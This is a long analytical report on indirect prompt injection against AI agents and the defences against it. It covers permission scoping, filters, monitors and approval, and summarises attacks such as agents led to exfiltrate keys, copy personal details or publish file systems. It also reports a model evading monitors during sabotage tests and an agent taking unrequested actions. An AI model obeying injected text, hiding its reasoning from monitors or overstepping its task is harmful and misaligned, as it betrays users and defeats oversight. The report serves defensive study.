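In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) give the base figures that Google leaves out. They searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. These pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample.

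Site operators placed 80.6% of the injections, often in technical headers that visitors never see. Many of the operators' injections were defensive, meant to expose AI crawlers or stop them from taking content. Contributors such as people posting job advertisements accounted for 17.6%, and comments and other user posts for 1.8%. These last two groups are closer to the GitHub and Cline attacks, where an outsider wrote on somebody else's site.

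Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed injections, using 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. The rate of obedience reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its original structure, which seems to help a model distinguish a hidden comment from the main text. These rates apply to the crude injections people put on websites, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would obey text that an attacker had tuned for it.

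The security company Forcepoint saw more organisation in its findings. It found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found coordinated campaigns. Shared templates are weak evidence of organisation on their own, because people may be copying each other. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates produced 95% of all their cases, including the harmless ones.

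More recent reports describe attempts to make money. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents this way. Both reports fit Google's expectation of growth, but neither gives a rate to compare with the earlier figures.

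All these counts also miss the places where much of the damage could happen. EchoLeak arrived by email, the ServiceNow attack in an internal ticket and the Bankr attack on X. Common Crawl doesn't contain private mailboxes or company ticket systems, and Google notes that the crawl leaves out most social media. Injections emailed to the supplier-mail assistant wouldn't appear in any of these counts.

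### Attacks that nobody publishes

Researchers publish the attack demonstrations that work. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. These attacks prove that the weaknesses exist, but the count leaves out any agents the teams tried and failed to break. Some researchers, including Invariant Labs and AppOmni, also sell a remedy, so they have a reason to choose cases their products would catch.

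Companies have even less reason to announce that a gateway blocked a bad request. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* covers a rare exception. The firm Forever Security found a file disguised as engineering notes in a customer's downloads folder. It instructed coding agents to install malware and send out login tokens. The firm says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, then reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It advises users to keep approval steps and sandboxes on, but one stopped attack can't show how often these controls work.

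Even a complete list of successful attacks could mislead without a record of the failed ones. Suppose that 100 injections succeed in a year, 90 of them because agents had access they didn't need. Companies then remove all the excess access, and the next year only 10 succeed, all using permissions that the task required. Someone who counted only the successes would conclude that access controls never stop prompt injection, even though they had just prevented 90 attacks. The present count of four to one may likewise reflect how badly companies configured their first agents, and attackers' preference for easy targets.

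Attacks that nobody noticed are also missing from the record, and this supports the critics' case. People noticed the Cline attack because the attacker published a tampered package, and the Bankr theft because a large sum moved on a public ledger. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the attacker's email told Copilot not to mention the email. The logs of such an attack can look normal, as in the Australian guidance's procurement scenario. Microsoft's finding of no known exploitation is therefore reassuring only to the extent that someone could have recognised an attack in the logs.

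## How narrowly permissions can be fitted to a task

Four of the five published attacks used access the agent did not need. Removing that access would have stopped them, so it matters how much an organisation can remove before the agent stops being useful. Anyone can count the files and recipients an attacker could still reach, but it is harder to work out what a task needs and write rules for it before the agent reads anything dangerous.

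### Three settings for the supplier-mail assistant

Suppose six registered suppliers have written this morning, and the employee asks the assistant to answer them and attach the current price list. The company could choose among three scopes for the assistant's permissions.

| Setting | Files it can open | Whom it can write to | Worst remaining loss | Who could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole drive | 5,000 | Anyone | Every file on the drive | Anyone who can email the employee |
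| Supplier folder | 40 | Anyone | All 40 supplier files | Anyone who can email the employee |
| This task only | 1 | Six suppliers | A wrong price, or a price sent to the wrong supplier | One of the six suppliers |

Limiting the agent to the supplier folder instead of the whole drive puts 99.2% of the files out of its reach, but it may reduce the loss from an attack by much less. The 40 files still within reach include the supplier contracts, which an attacker who writes to a purchasing department probably wants, and the attacker can still have the agent send them to any address.

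Under the narrowest setting, the assistant can send only six combinations of file and recipient, all of which the employee requested. Suppose the company also lets the assistant open messages only from those six addresses, and its mail system rejects forged senders. A stranger then cannot plant an instruction or receive a file. An attack would have to come from one of the six suppliers or from someone who has taken over a supplier's mailbox.

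That attacker can still do harm because the rules cover only the address and the attachment, and the assistant writes the text of the reply. Supplier A could hide an instruction to tell supplier B that the company now pays €8 for a valve listed at €10. Or it could hide an instruction to include B's quoted price in the reply to A, so that A can undercut B. The outgoing mail gateway would allow either email because the recipient is permitted and the attachment is correct.

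The company could reduce the possible damage further by limiting the assistant to one message for each of the six addresses. At most six bad replies could then go out, and an employee could read that many drafts before they are sent. Replacing free text with a standard note would remove the problem entirely, but then the assistant couldn't answer the suppliers' questions.

The narrowest setting is also correct for only one morning, so the company has to rewrite it for every task. The next day, different suppliers will write, and one of them may need a drawing instead of the price list.

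### Who could write the rules

An administrator can write rules in advance and check them carefully, but doesn't know who will email a purchasing assistant tomorrow. The rules therefore have to cover everything the assistant might reasonably need, so they end up allowing access to something like the supplier folder.

The employee knows what today's task is, so asking them each morning to choose which files and addresses the assistant may use would produce narrow rules. But this would take up much of the time the assistant saves. Employees also aren't security specialists, and someone in a hurry will tend to choose whatever setting stops the error messages.

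A model could read the request and write the permission rules. From "answer today's supplier emails and attach the current price list", it can work out that the task needs one file and the ability to send mail. It can't work out the suppliers' addresses from the request, because they are in the mailbox, which also contains the attack. Ordinary code can compare today's senders with the supplier register and permit only addresses that appear in both, but many tasks have no such register.

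In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) explain why this problem is new by comparing agents with phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of things known to its developer, who chooses permissions from a list and shows them to the user at installation. Anyone with the code can check whether the app needs those permissions. With an agent, no developer knows the tasks in advance and there is no fixed program to inspect, because the same model can carry out almost any task someone describes. The only statement of purpose is the user's request, and the next request may change it.

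Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would deny it everything else in GitLab and in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs different permissions, but its context already contains text from the issue page that an outsider may have written. Clearing the context and setting a new policy from the new request would be safe, but the agent would forget what it had learned. If the context is kept, an attacker's text may influence the choice of new permissions. The researchers leave this as an open research problem and suggest policy languages precise enough for software to calculate how each new rule changes the agent's total privileges.

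They also examined 11 published attacks on real products and listed the security principles each one violated. Least privilege appears in six of the lists, and secure information flow, the control of where data may travel, appears in all 11. This result is less favourable to ordinary access control than the four-to-one count in the previous section, although the two aren't directly comparable. An attack can violate several principles at once, and fixing any one of those violations might have stopped it.

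Even in the six, the right permission often depended on the request. Devin, a coding agent, had a tool that could expose a port on its machine to the internet so that users could test their programs. An injected instruction got Devin to publish its whole file system with this tool. Limiting the tool to a fixed list of safe ports may be difficult, because which ports are safe may depend on what the user is building.

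### Progent's rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system for writing such rules and tested how well a model can write them. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of policies. A policy says whether it allows or forbids a call, names the tool, and gives conditions on the call's arguments. It also has a priority and a fallback, which determines what happens when Progent blocks the call. A rule for the supplier-mail assistant, in the notation they use, could look like this:

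```
allow send_email
when { recipient in [the six supplier addresses]
       and attachment == "price_list.pdf" }
fallback return "Not allowed. Try other tools or parameters."
priority 1
```

Progent checks policies with higher priority first. When priorities are equal, it checks policies that forbid a call before those that allow it. If no policy matches a call, Progent blocks it. The fallback can end the run, ask the user, or, as in this example, return a message to the agent so that it can try to finish the task in a permitted way. Two programs help policy writers. One finds conditions that make no sense for an argument's type, and the other warns when two policies for the same tool could apply to the same call.

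The rule does not restrict the body of the email. Progent can check an argument against a text pattern, so a company could require a standard note, but pattern matching cannot verify that a sentence in a freely written reply quotes the right price.

Progent combines general policies that a person writes once with task-specific policies that a model can write from the user's request. The model writes the first task policies before the agent has read any outside content, so an attacker can't influence them if the user is honest.

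#### Changing the rules during a task

Some tasks need their rules changed partway through. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks a banking agent to send money to Apple based on past transactions, but the agent doesn't yet know the account number, so the first policy has to permit a transfer to any recipient. Once a trusted lookup tool returns Apple's account, Progent can narrow the policy to that account.

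Other tasks need broader permissions. For example, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack for the company website may find that one employee has posted a link to a blog. Opening the link would be useful, but the user's request didn't mention it. The agent needs the new permission only because of a Slack message, which is also where an attacker would put a malicious link.

Progent makes such changes in two steps. A model first decides whether the latest tool call could require an update. It sees only the call and not its result, which keeps any attacker's text in the result from influencing the decision. If an update is needed, a model then reads the result and rewrites the task policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies this second step as a weakness, because hostile instructions in the result may lead the model to relax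 the restrictions.

In the tests for their first version, Shi and colleagues let the model narrow or widen the rules without approval. The latest version narrows them automatically but requires approval to widen them. Only about 6% of updates widen the rules, so a person would rarely have to approve one.

#### What the tests showed

In the latest version, rules written by a model reduce attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another test set, they reduce it from 70.3% to 3.9%. Attack success falls to 0% when a person reviews the changes on AgentDojo or writes the rules on ASB.

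The 0% attack success rates are less impressive than they look because the rules only had to block actions the agents didn't need. In ASB, the attacker adds a malicious tool to the agent's toolset and wins if the agent calls it. The hand-written rules permit only tools that the developer trusts, so they rule out the attack by definition. In a third test, an attacker poisons the notes of an agent that handles medical records to make the agent delete a database. Shi and colleagues forbade the delete command, which no normal user of that agent needs, so the rules again excluded the attack by definition and its success rate fell to 0%. These results confirm that forbidding an unneeded action stops attacks that depend on it, but they don't cover attacks that use actions the agent needs.

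The zero attack success rate on AgentDojo assumes a security-conscious user who never grants unrestricted access to a tool such as the one that sends money, and who rejects any change that would add a malicious address. Real users often approve everything, as Invariant Labs observed in the GitHub case. Shi and colleagues also simulated such a user by automatically approving every request while running attacks aimed at the update step. They report that attack success rose only slightly, even when a program searched for effective wordings.

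The first version's overall attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.2%, and it rose to 4.0% under attacks that told the model to permit more tools. But in the banking setting, one such attack raised the rate from 2.8% to 12.5% by adding a single sentence, so a more persistent attacker might have done better.

Shi and colleagues also left two AgentDojo attacks out of the latest results. In both, planted text persuades a travel agent to prefer a different, genuine hotel. They argue that someone who controls the hotel information could falsify it, and even a person couldn't tell. That is a fair reason to exclude false hotel reviews, but these attacks need only the permissions of the task, so the 1.0% leaves out some of the cases that critics of Zero Trust care about most. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the least privilege for a task, or attacks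 on the agent's written answer.

The tested rules were also broader than the supplier example's tightest setting. In the first version's AgentDojo tests, a general policy allowed common read-only tools in every task. Under similar rules, the supplier-mail assistant could open all 5,000 files, and the outgoing mail rule would have to keep them inside the company. Shi and colleagues warn that reading private data can be a high-risk action.

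Agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it, provided that the rules could change. In the Slack setting, the first version's agents completed 61.9% of the tasks under fixed rules and 90.5% once a model could update them. Only the stronger models handled updates well. With four weaker ones, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, updates improved task completion little and let substantially more attacks through. Average time per task rose from 4.5 to 13.25 seconds, and almost all of the increase came from having a model write and update the rules. Checking the calls against the rules took only about 0.002 seconds per task.

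### A separate component that approves each action

A company that can't write narrow rules for every task could keep somewhat broader permissions and have another component approve each action. Accountants call this separation of duties. The person who requests a payment, for example, can't also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this to agents that run commands on a computer.

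The design has four roles. A planner drafts an action. A policy gate, which is ordinary code with 17 rules, allows the action, denies it, or refers it to a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor later reviews the log. The planner can submit an action as a form with fixed fields, such as the operation and the full path of the file, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command that someone may have written to be misread. Each approval applies to the exact bytes that will run, and the executor can use it only once.

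Jing added both conditions on approvals after tests showed what could go wrong without them. The first implementation checked only the description of the action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace the script and run the new one. In two of seven such tests, the replacement script deleted a decoy file. Another version let an agent reuse an old approval.

The test set has 313 cases, including 54 normal tasks, 74 openly dangerous commands and 122 commands that disguise a forbidden action, for instance by writing a file path in an unusual way. The rest tamper with approvals or break parts of the system to see whether it fails safely. Jing calculated the main attack success rate from the 117 disguised commands that could run.

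| Configuration | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox, which lets the agent write only to its working folder, caused the last large drop. A rule that checks the text of commands must cover every way of naming a file, while the operating system checks which file the command finally reaches. The sandbox also caused all the lost work. Six of the 54 normal tasks failed because it blocked files in a temporary area that the gate allowed. Making the gate and the sandbox allow the same files might recover some of those tasks.

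Most of the sandbox's effect in that table comes from a model of its behaviour. When Jing ran commands against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated (7.6%) had an effect, which is close to the modelled rate, but the individual cases differed. Three commands deleted files inside the working folder, and one result was contaminated by the agent's scratch files. The fifth was a true escape. It deleted a file on a different drive because the sandbox guarded deletions only on the drive that held the working folder.

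The 7.7% excludes openly dangerous commands, for which the deployed system has a false-allow rate of 23.0%, consistent with 17 of the 74 cases. A strict scoring rule probably explains part of this. Jing counts a request for human approval as if the action had run, because an unattended agent might approve its own request. The same rule distorts a comparison with models that had only a written instruction to seek approval before dangerous actions. In that test, GPT-6 Astra was scored as permitting all 59 disguised attacks and Claude Opus 5 as permitting 53, but these counts include any cases where the model asked for approval as instructed.

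Jing, an independent researcher working alone, built both the system and the tests, but finalized the tests before running any version of the system. The tests start with a command the agent has already chosen, so they don't measure how often an injected email would produce such a command. They also concentrate on actions that are dangerous no matter who wants them, such as changing protected system files. Emailing a contract is different because the purchasing employee sometimes wants the agent to do it.

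### Permissions along a chain of agents

Separation of duties also assumes that the approver is independent. According to an industry analysis that Jing cites, agents can get around the separation by routing requests through each other, much as the ServiceNow agent did when it recruited a more capable one. Jing's tests don't cover agents that collude.

Dantuluri and Sundi's broker only lets permissions narrow along a chain of agents, but a token's permissions stay the same until it expires or someone revokes it. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) ask what should happen if one agent in the chain turns out to be compromised while the others still hold valid credentials.

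They distinguish the authority an agent has received, *D*, from the authority it may use at the moment, *E*. No agent's *D* can exceed any of the grants above it in the chain. At each request the policy decision point calculates

E = D ∩ C ∩ K,

where *C* is the set of actions allowed in the current state of this branch of the work, and *K* is the set the policy allows given the latest security reports on the agent and those above it. Because *E* is an intersection, a security report can take actions away but can never add one that the agent hadn't received.

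Suppose the supplier-mail assistant hands the price list to a drafting agent, which hands the finished reply to a sending agent. The sending agent may read the draft and send it, so its *D* is {read, send}. A monitor then reports that the assistant has been acting strangely. The sending agent has done nothing wrong and its credentials are still valid, but the policy can now reduce its *E* to {read}, which prevents it from sending the reply.

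Reports are also sent upwards, so if the drafting agent encounters a suspicious text, the policy can restrict what the assistant does with the results of that job while the assistant's unrelated work continues. A branch can be in a normal state, a restricted state or a "jail" state, in which only a few harmless actions are allowed. If a required report is missing or out of date, the decision point denies the request.

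The idea addresses a real gap, since a chain of agents can carry an injection far from the email where it started. Khan and Syed present it as a model with worked examples but no measurements. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy engine could make the same decisions if it had the state of the whole chain. The larger limitation is that something outside the model has to detect the compromise. If nobody reports the injected email, every agent keeps its full *D*, and a report that arrives after the contract has been sent out can't recover it.

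### Tasks whose needs nobody knows in advance

The tightest setting for the supplier-mail assistant was possible because the request specified the price list and the email tool has a recipient and an attachment that a rule can check. Many tasks that companies want to give agents lack a specified object, a tool with details that a rule can check, or both.

Permissions are hard to fit to an open-ended request such as "deal with whatever the suppliers need today". If one supplier disputes an invoice, the assistant needs the invoice and the delivery record. The company could allow access in advance to both folders and everything else a supplier might ask about, but that would return it to the broad settings. It could let a model add permissions as needed, but then the supplier's email would influence what the assistant may open. It could also ask the employee to approve each addition. This works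 well if approval requests are rare, as they were in Progent's tests, but those tests used tasks with fairly definite goals. An open-ended task could produce many more requests, and each would look reasonable, because reading the disputed invoice is the natural next step whether or not the dispute is genuine.

Permissions are also hard to write for browser agents, which act by clicking and typing. A rule about clicking a certain point on the screen doesn't work, since the same click might open a menu on one page and confirm a payment on another. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites. These show what a click does, such as posting a comment or changing a password. But the system needs information from each website's developers about what the messages mean, and predicting the right policy from the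 user's request is still unsolved.

In one of the 11 cases, a user asked OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, to look into an issue on GitHub. Operator followed a link in the issue to a page where the attacker had left instructions to open the settings of another site where the user was logged in, copy the personal details there and paste them into a text box. It did so, and the attacker received the details as soon as they were pasted. A rule limiting the agent to GitHub would have stopped this, and the task didn't obviously need any other site.

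Permissions are harder to fit to a request to find the cheapest supplier of a certain valve, because the user can't list the sites beforehand. Least privilege still helps. Comparing public prices requires no logins, so the agent can use a fresh browser without any accounts, which leaves few personal details to expose. To place the order too, the agent would need an account and a means of payment on a site it found itself. A spending limit would cap the loss but wouldn't help the agent judge whether the shop was honest.

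Permissions are hardest to fit narrowly to general computer use, because one tool, the command line, can do almost anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not before running ping, which only checks whether a server responds. An injected instruction made it read secret keys from a file and ping an address that contained them. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. Permission to use ping was broader than it seemed because the address could contain any text.

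Operating-system rules suit such agents better, as the sandbox did in Jing's tests, because they don't depend on a command's wording, but they are coarser. A sandbox can confine a coding agent to one project folder and a few network addresses for months without anyone predicting individual tasks, but an injected instruction can still change the code in that folder. Shi and colleagues say Progent doesn't yet work for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and suggest limiting clicks to certain regions of the screen as future work. CaMeL, a design that plans its tool calls from the user's request, likewise assumes tools whose calls have a clear meaning.

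Per-task permissions therefore come closest to solving prompt injection for routine jobs with well-defined tools, and such jobs may be common in business. A company can also make more of its work routine, for example by having the assistant answer price requests automatically and pass disputed invoices to a person. Christodorescu and colleagues consider least privilege a necessary part of any defence against prompt injection and want it combined with methods that separate instructions from data. They doubt that even perfect separation would be enough. An agent that ignores every command in a supplier's email must still use the information in it, and a false amount in the email can end up in a payment the agent is allowed to make.

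## Whether a hijacked request can be recognised

An attacker can misuse the supplier-mail assistant's permissions, no matter how narrowly the company fits them to its task. To refuse only the attacker's requests, the company would have to check what each request is for. No system can observe that directly, so the company has to infer it from other evidence.

### Identity and attestation

A cryptographic identity check verifies that an agent holds the right key. A hijacked agent still holds that key, so the check can't distinguish it from one that hasn't been hijacked. In traditional attestation, a machine sends a signed report of the programs it is running, and a verifier compares the report with the approved versions. This detects tampering with the agent's code, but an injected email changes neither the code nor the model, so the report still matches.

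Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, apply attestation to an agent's actions instead. They study high-performance computing clusters, which are groups of machines that researchers share for large calculations. According to *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), security on such clusters usually covers a user's whole account rather than the specific task the user has given an agent. Li and colleagues assume that an agent with valid credentials has been hijacked, for example by an instruction hidden in the header of a telescope image. If its user belongs to three projects, the agent can read the data of all three, even when its current job concerns only one. It can also hide stolen data in the encrypted messages it sends to its language model, because the cluster has to let those messages through.

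The AEGIS system gives each agent a profile that lists the folders it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may start, how much data it may move, and whether it may exchange data with other agents. The user can write the profile, adapt a template, or have a model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the program that schedules work on the cluster, so that nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

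A probe in the operating system then records each time the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to an address, sends data or starts a program. Once a second, the machine signs these records and a fingerprint of the agent's running process, and sends them to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, cuts its access to shared storage, suspends it, or ends it and revokes the credentials. The verifier also compares agents with each other. If one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, AEGIS raises an alert, because the two may be secretly passing data.

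Li and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks. Three planted instructions, one in shared data, one in a temporary folder on a machine with several users, and one in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, several agents worked together to get data out. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of half a second, mostly because the test started the attacks halfway through a one-second recording period. By the time they were detected, the agents had sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is very little of a research dataset but enough to hold a 256-bit encryption key (32 bytes). AEGIS reacts after the agent has acted, whereas an ordinary enforcement point holds a request until it is allowed or denied.

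In a simulated comparison on the same four attacks, a scanner for sensitive data in network traffic, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two. AEGIS caught all four with an optional search for known injection phrases, but that search is off by default, and without it AEGIS missed the compromised tool. AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions in six workflows, but 42 actions are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A system that wrongly flagged 7% of harmless actions would still have about a 5% chance of raising no alerts in 42.

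AEGIS checks whether an action stays within the profile. Li and colleagues criticise existing tools for checking "identity, but not intent", but AEGIS doesn't check intent either, and they acknowledge that it can't count a permitted action as a violation. If the supplier-mail assistant's profile let it write to today's six suppliers, AEGIS would allow an email that told one supplier another's price. AEGIS does add a way to limit permissions to what a task needs on a system whose accounts allow much more. This helps the case for Zero Trust, but it doesn't settle whether anyone can recognise a hijacked request.

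### Input filters and *The Attacker Moves Second*

An input filter checks text before the model acts on it. The filter's makers expect a hijacking attempt to contain something that reads like a command to a machine, but an attacker can make one sound like the honest requests that fill suppliers' emails. One text that got past a filter called Protect AI was written as a note about a company policy that required anyone who moved a calendar appointment to delete a certain tracking file.

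That text comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the most thorough test of such defences. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten address prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

| Approach | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
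|---|---|---|
| Wording that marks trusted text, repeats the user's request or discourages harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that detects malicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
| A hidden test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

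Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. In each, the attacker proposed a text, scored how the defended system responded, kept the most promising attempts and revised them. The gradient attack used the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would help. The reinforcement learning attack trained an attacking model that learned from its successes. In the search attack, a language model rewrote the best attempts, using up to 800 queries to the target. The fourth was a contest with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

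Participants beat every challenge in the contest. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. This compares many people with a single run of the program, so it doesn't mean that a typical person does better. Only one of the three people who attempted all 29 beat the program, with 75%.

The percentages for the filters come from tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. GPT-5 Mini was more resistant, but the search attack still succeeded against it in 49% to 81% of cases, depending on the filter. AgentDojo's fixed attack text never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence.

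The attackers had advantages that an outsider might lack. For example, the search program received each filter's confidence score for whether a text was malicious. Nasr and colleagues defend this as normal practice in security research, where a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. They left out defences that fix the agent's tool calls before it reads outside content, because most of the attacks they used couldn't succeed against such defences.

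### A hundred false alarms for each true one

Even a very good filter has a problem with rare attacks. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests a day and one of them is hijacked. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest requests. On an average day it raises

0.99 × 1 = 0.99 true alarms and 0.01 × 9,999 ≈ 100 false ones.

An employee who investigates an alarm therefore has about a 1% chance of finding an attack. At two minutes per alarm, checking them all takes more than three hours a day. If 100 of the 10,000 requests were hijacked, half the alarms would be true, so the same detector would seem far better at a company under heavy attack. With only one attack a day, half the alarms would be true only if the detector flagged about one legitimate request in 10,000.

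Blocking flagged requests automatically would save the employee's time but also stop some legitimate tasks. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of its ordinary tasks without a filter and 39% with the Protect AI filter. With PromptGuard, it completed 72%, but AgentDojo's fixed attack still succeeded 26% of the time, down from 30% without a filter.

### Comparing each action with the task

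A second model can compare the user's request with the action the agent proposes and judge whether the action follows from the request. This comes closest to checking intention. If the employee asked the agent to send replies with a price list, an email that sends contracts to an unknown address looks wrong, however the attacker worded the instruction.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such a check in a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven were unrequested, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each action once, given the task and the circumstances. It flagged all seven unrequested actions and three of the required ones.

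The result is promising, but the test was small and had no attacker. The simulated agent overstepped on its own, and the reviewing model read the researcher's neutral description of each action. In a real system, the reviewing model might have to judge a raw tool call whose text an attacker had influenced.

Whoever designs the check must also decide how much the reviewing model may read. Suppose a supplier asks the purchasing assistant for a technical drawing. A reviewer that sees only the employee's request can't tell that the supplier asked for the drawing, so it may block a legitimate reply. If it also reads the supplier's email, it can see why the drawing is relevant, but an attacker can then use the email to give the reviewer instructions too.

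MELON, one of the 12 defences, tries to avoid this by running the agent twice. The second run replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the same documents. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the documents rather than the user. The search attack beat MELON in 76% of cases on one model without information about how it worked. With that information, the attack added a sentence telling any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the rest. The malicious call then appeared only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

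A vague task also gives the reviewer little to check the agent's actions against. An instruction like "Deal with whatever the suppliers need" could justify sending almost any business document. If an injection only makes the agent write a false summary, there is no suspicious action for the reviewer to notice.

### Monitoring for unusual behaviour

Behaviour monitoring looks for departures from what an agent usually does. Like a policy engine that considers a requester's history, it has little evidence to use when the attacker wants only a single contract. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, a monitor that checked each agent separately missed all four attacks because no single agent's behaviour was odd enough. A new agent has no history to compare with, and an agent whose tasks change daily may always look unusual.

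Some laboratories also monitor the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. This reasoning can reveal a hijacking that the action alone would not, for instance if the model writes that it is fetching a contract because of an instruction in an email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such monitoring inside the company, where an alert can page a person who stops the work. OpenAI based its monitoring of customers' tool-using agents on the same system.

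But OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating thoughts, and when testers instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, the monitors sometimes failed to catch it. These tests concerned a model that works against its developers, but an injected email could contain a similar instruction to avoid suspicion. The tests don't measure how often Astra would follow such an email.

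### The model's own resistance

The agent's model has access to more information than any other check, since it reads the user's request, the email and every tool result. It is also the component the attacker is trying to fool. The model can ignore an injection it recognises, but once fooled, it has no independent way to detect the error.

Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. The figures below come from two tests and can't be compared directly from one test to the other.

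| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own automated attacker | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own automated attacker | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Security firm Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Security firm Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Security firm Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 16.5% |
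| GPT-5.6 Sol | Security firm Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 20.0% |

The Astra figure dates from September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker, GPT-Red, that it used in the test, so the model may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the Sol percentage counts successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that a customer will be breached. The Gray Swan figures come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

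Anthropic also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if real websites resembled the tested ones, this result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

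1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

At Astra's 0.21%, the same formula gives 19%. The 1% figure is realistic. Anthropic tested an earlier browser agent with a program that combined attack techniques known to work and had 100 attempts per environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a result of 1% and describes it as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem.

However, real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates are probably lower because attacks succeed quickly in some situations and almost always fail in others. An attacker who keeps writing to one company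 may therefore never succeed, but one who writes once to each of 100 companies can still expect about one success if 1% of first attempts work.

The attack success rate also depends on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that final figure to 57.1%. VentureBeat reports a rate of 7.03% per attempt for the later Opus 4.8 in coding, or 2.09% with safeguards. The rise from zero doesn't necessarily mean the newer model was worse, because the attacks and the coding environment may have differed.

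### Human approval

Only the person approving an action knows what they wanted, but they see just what is on the screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in commercial products are a single line containing a raw command. In that format, a hijacked agent's request looks like any other technical step. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that the only alternative these products offer is often a model that approves actions itself, which gives the user little or no control.

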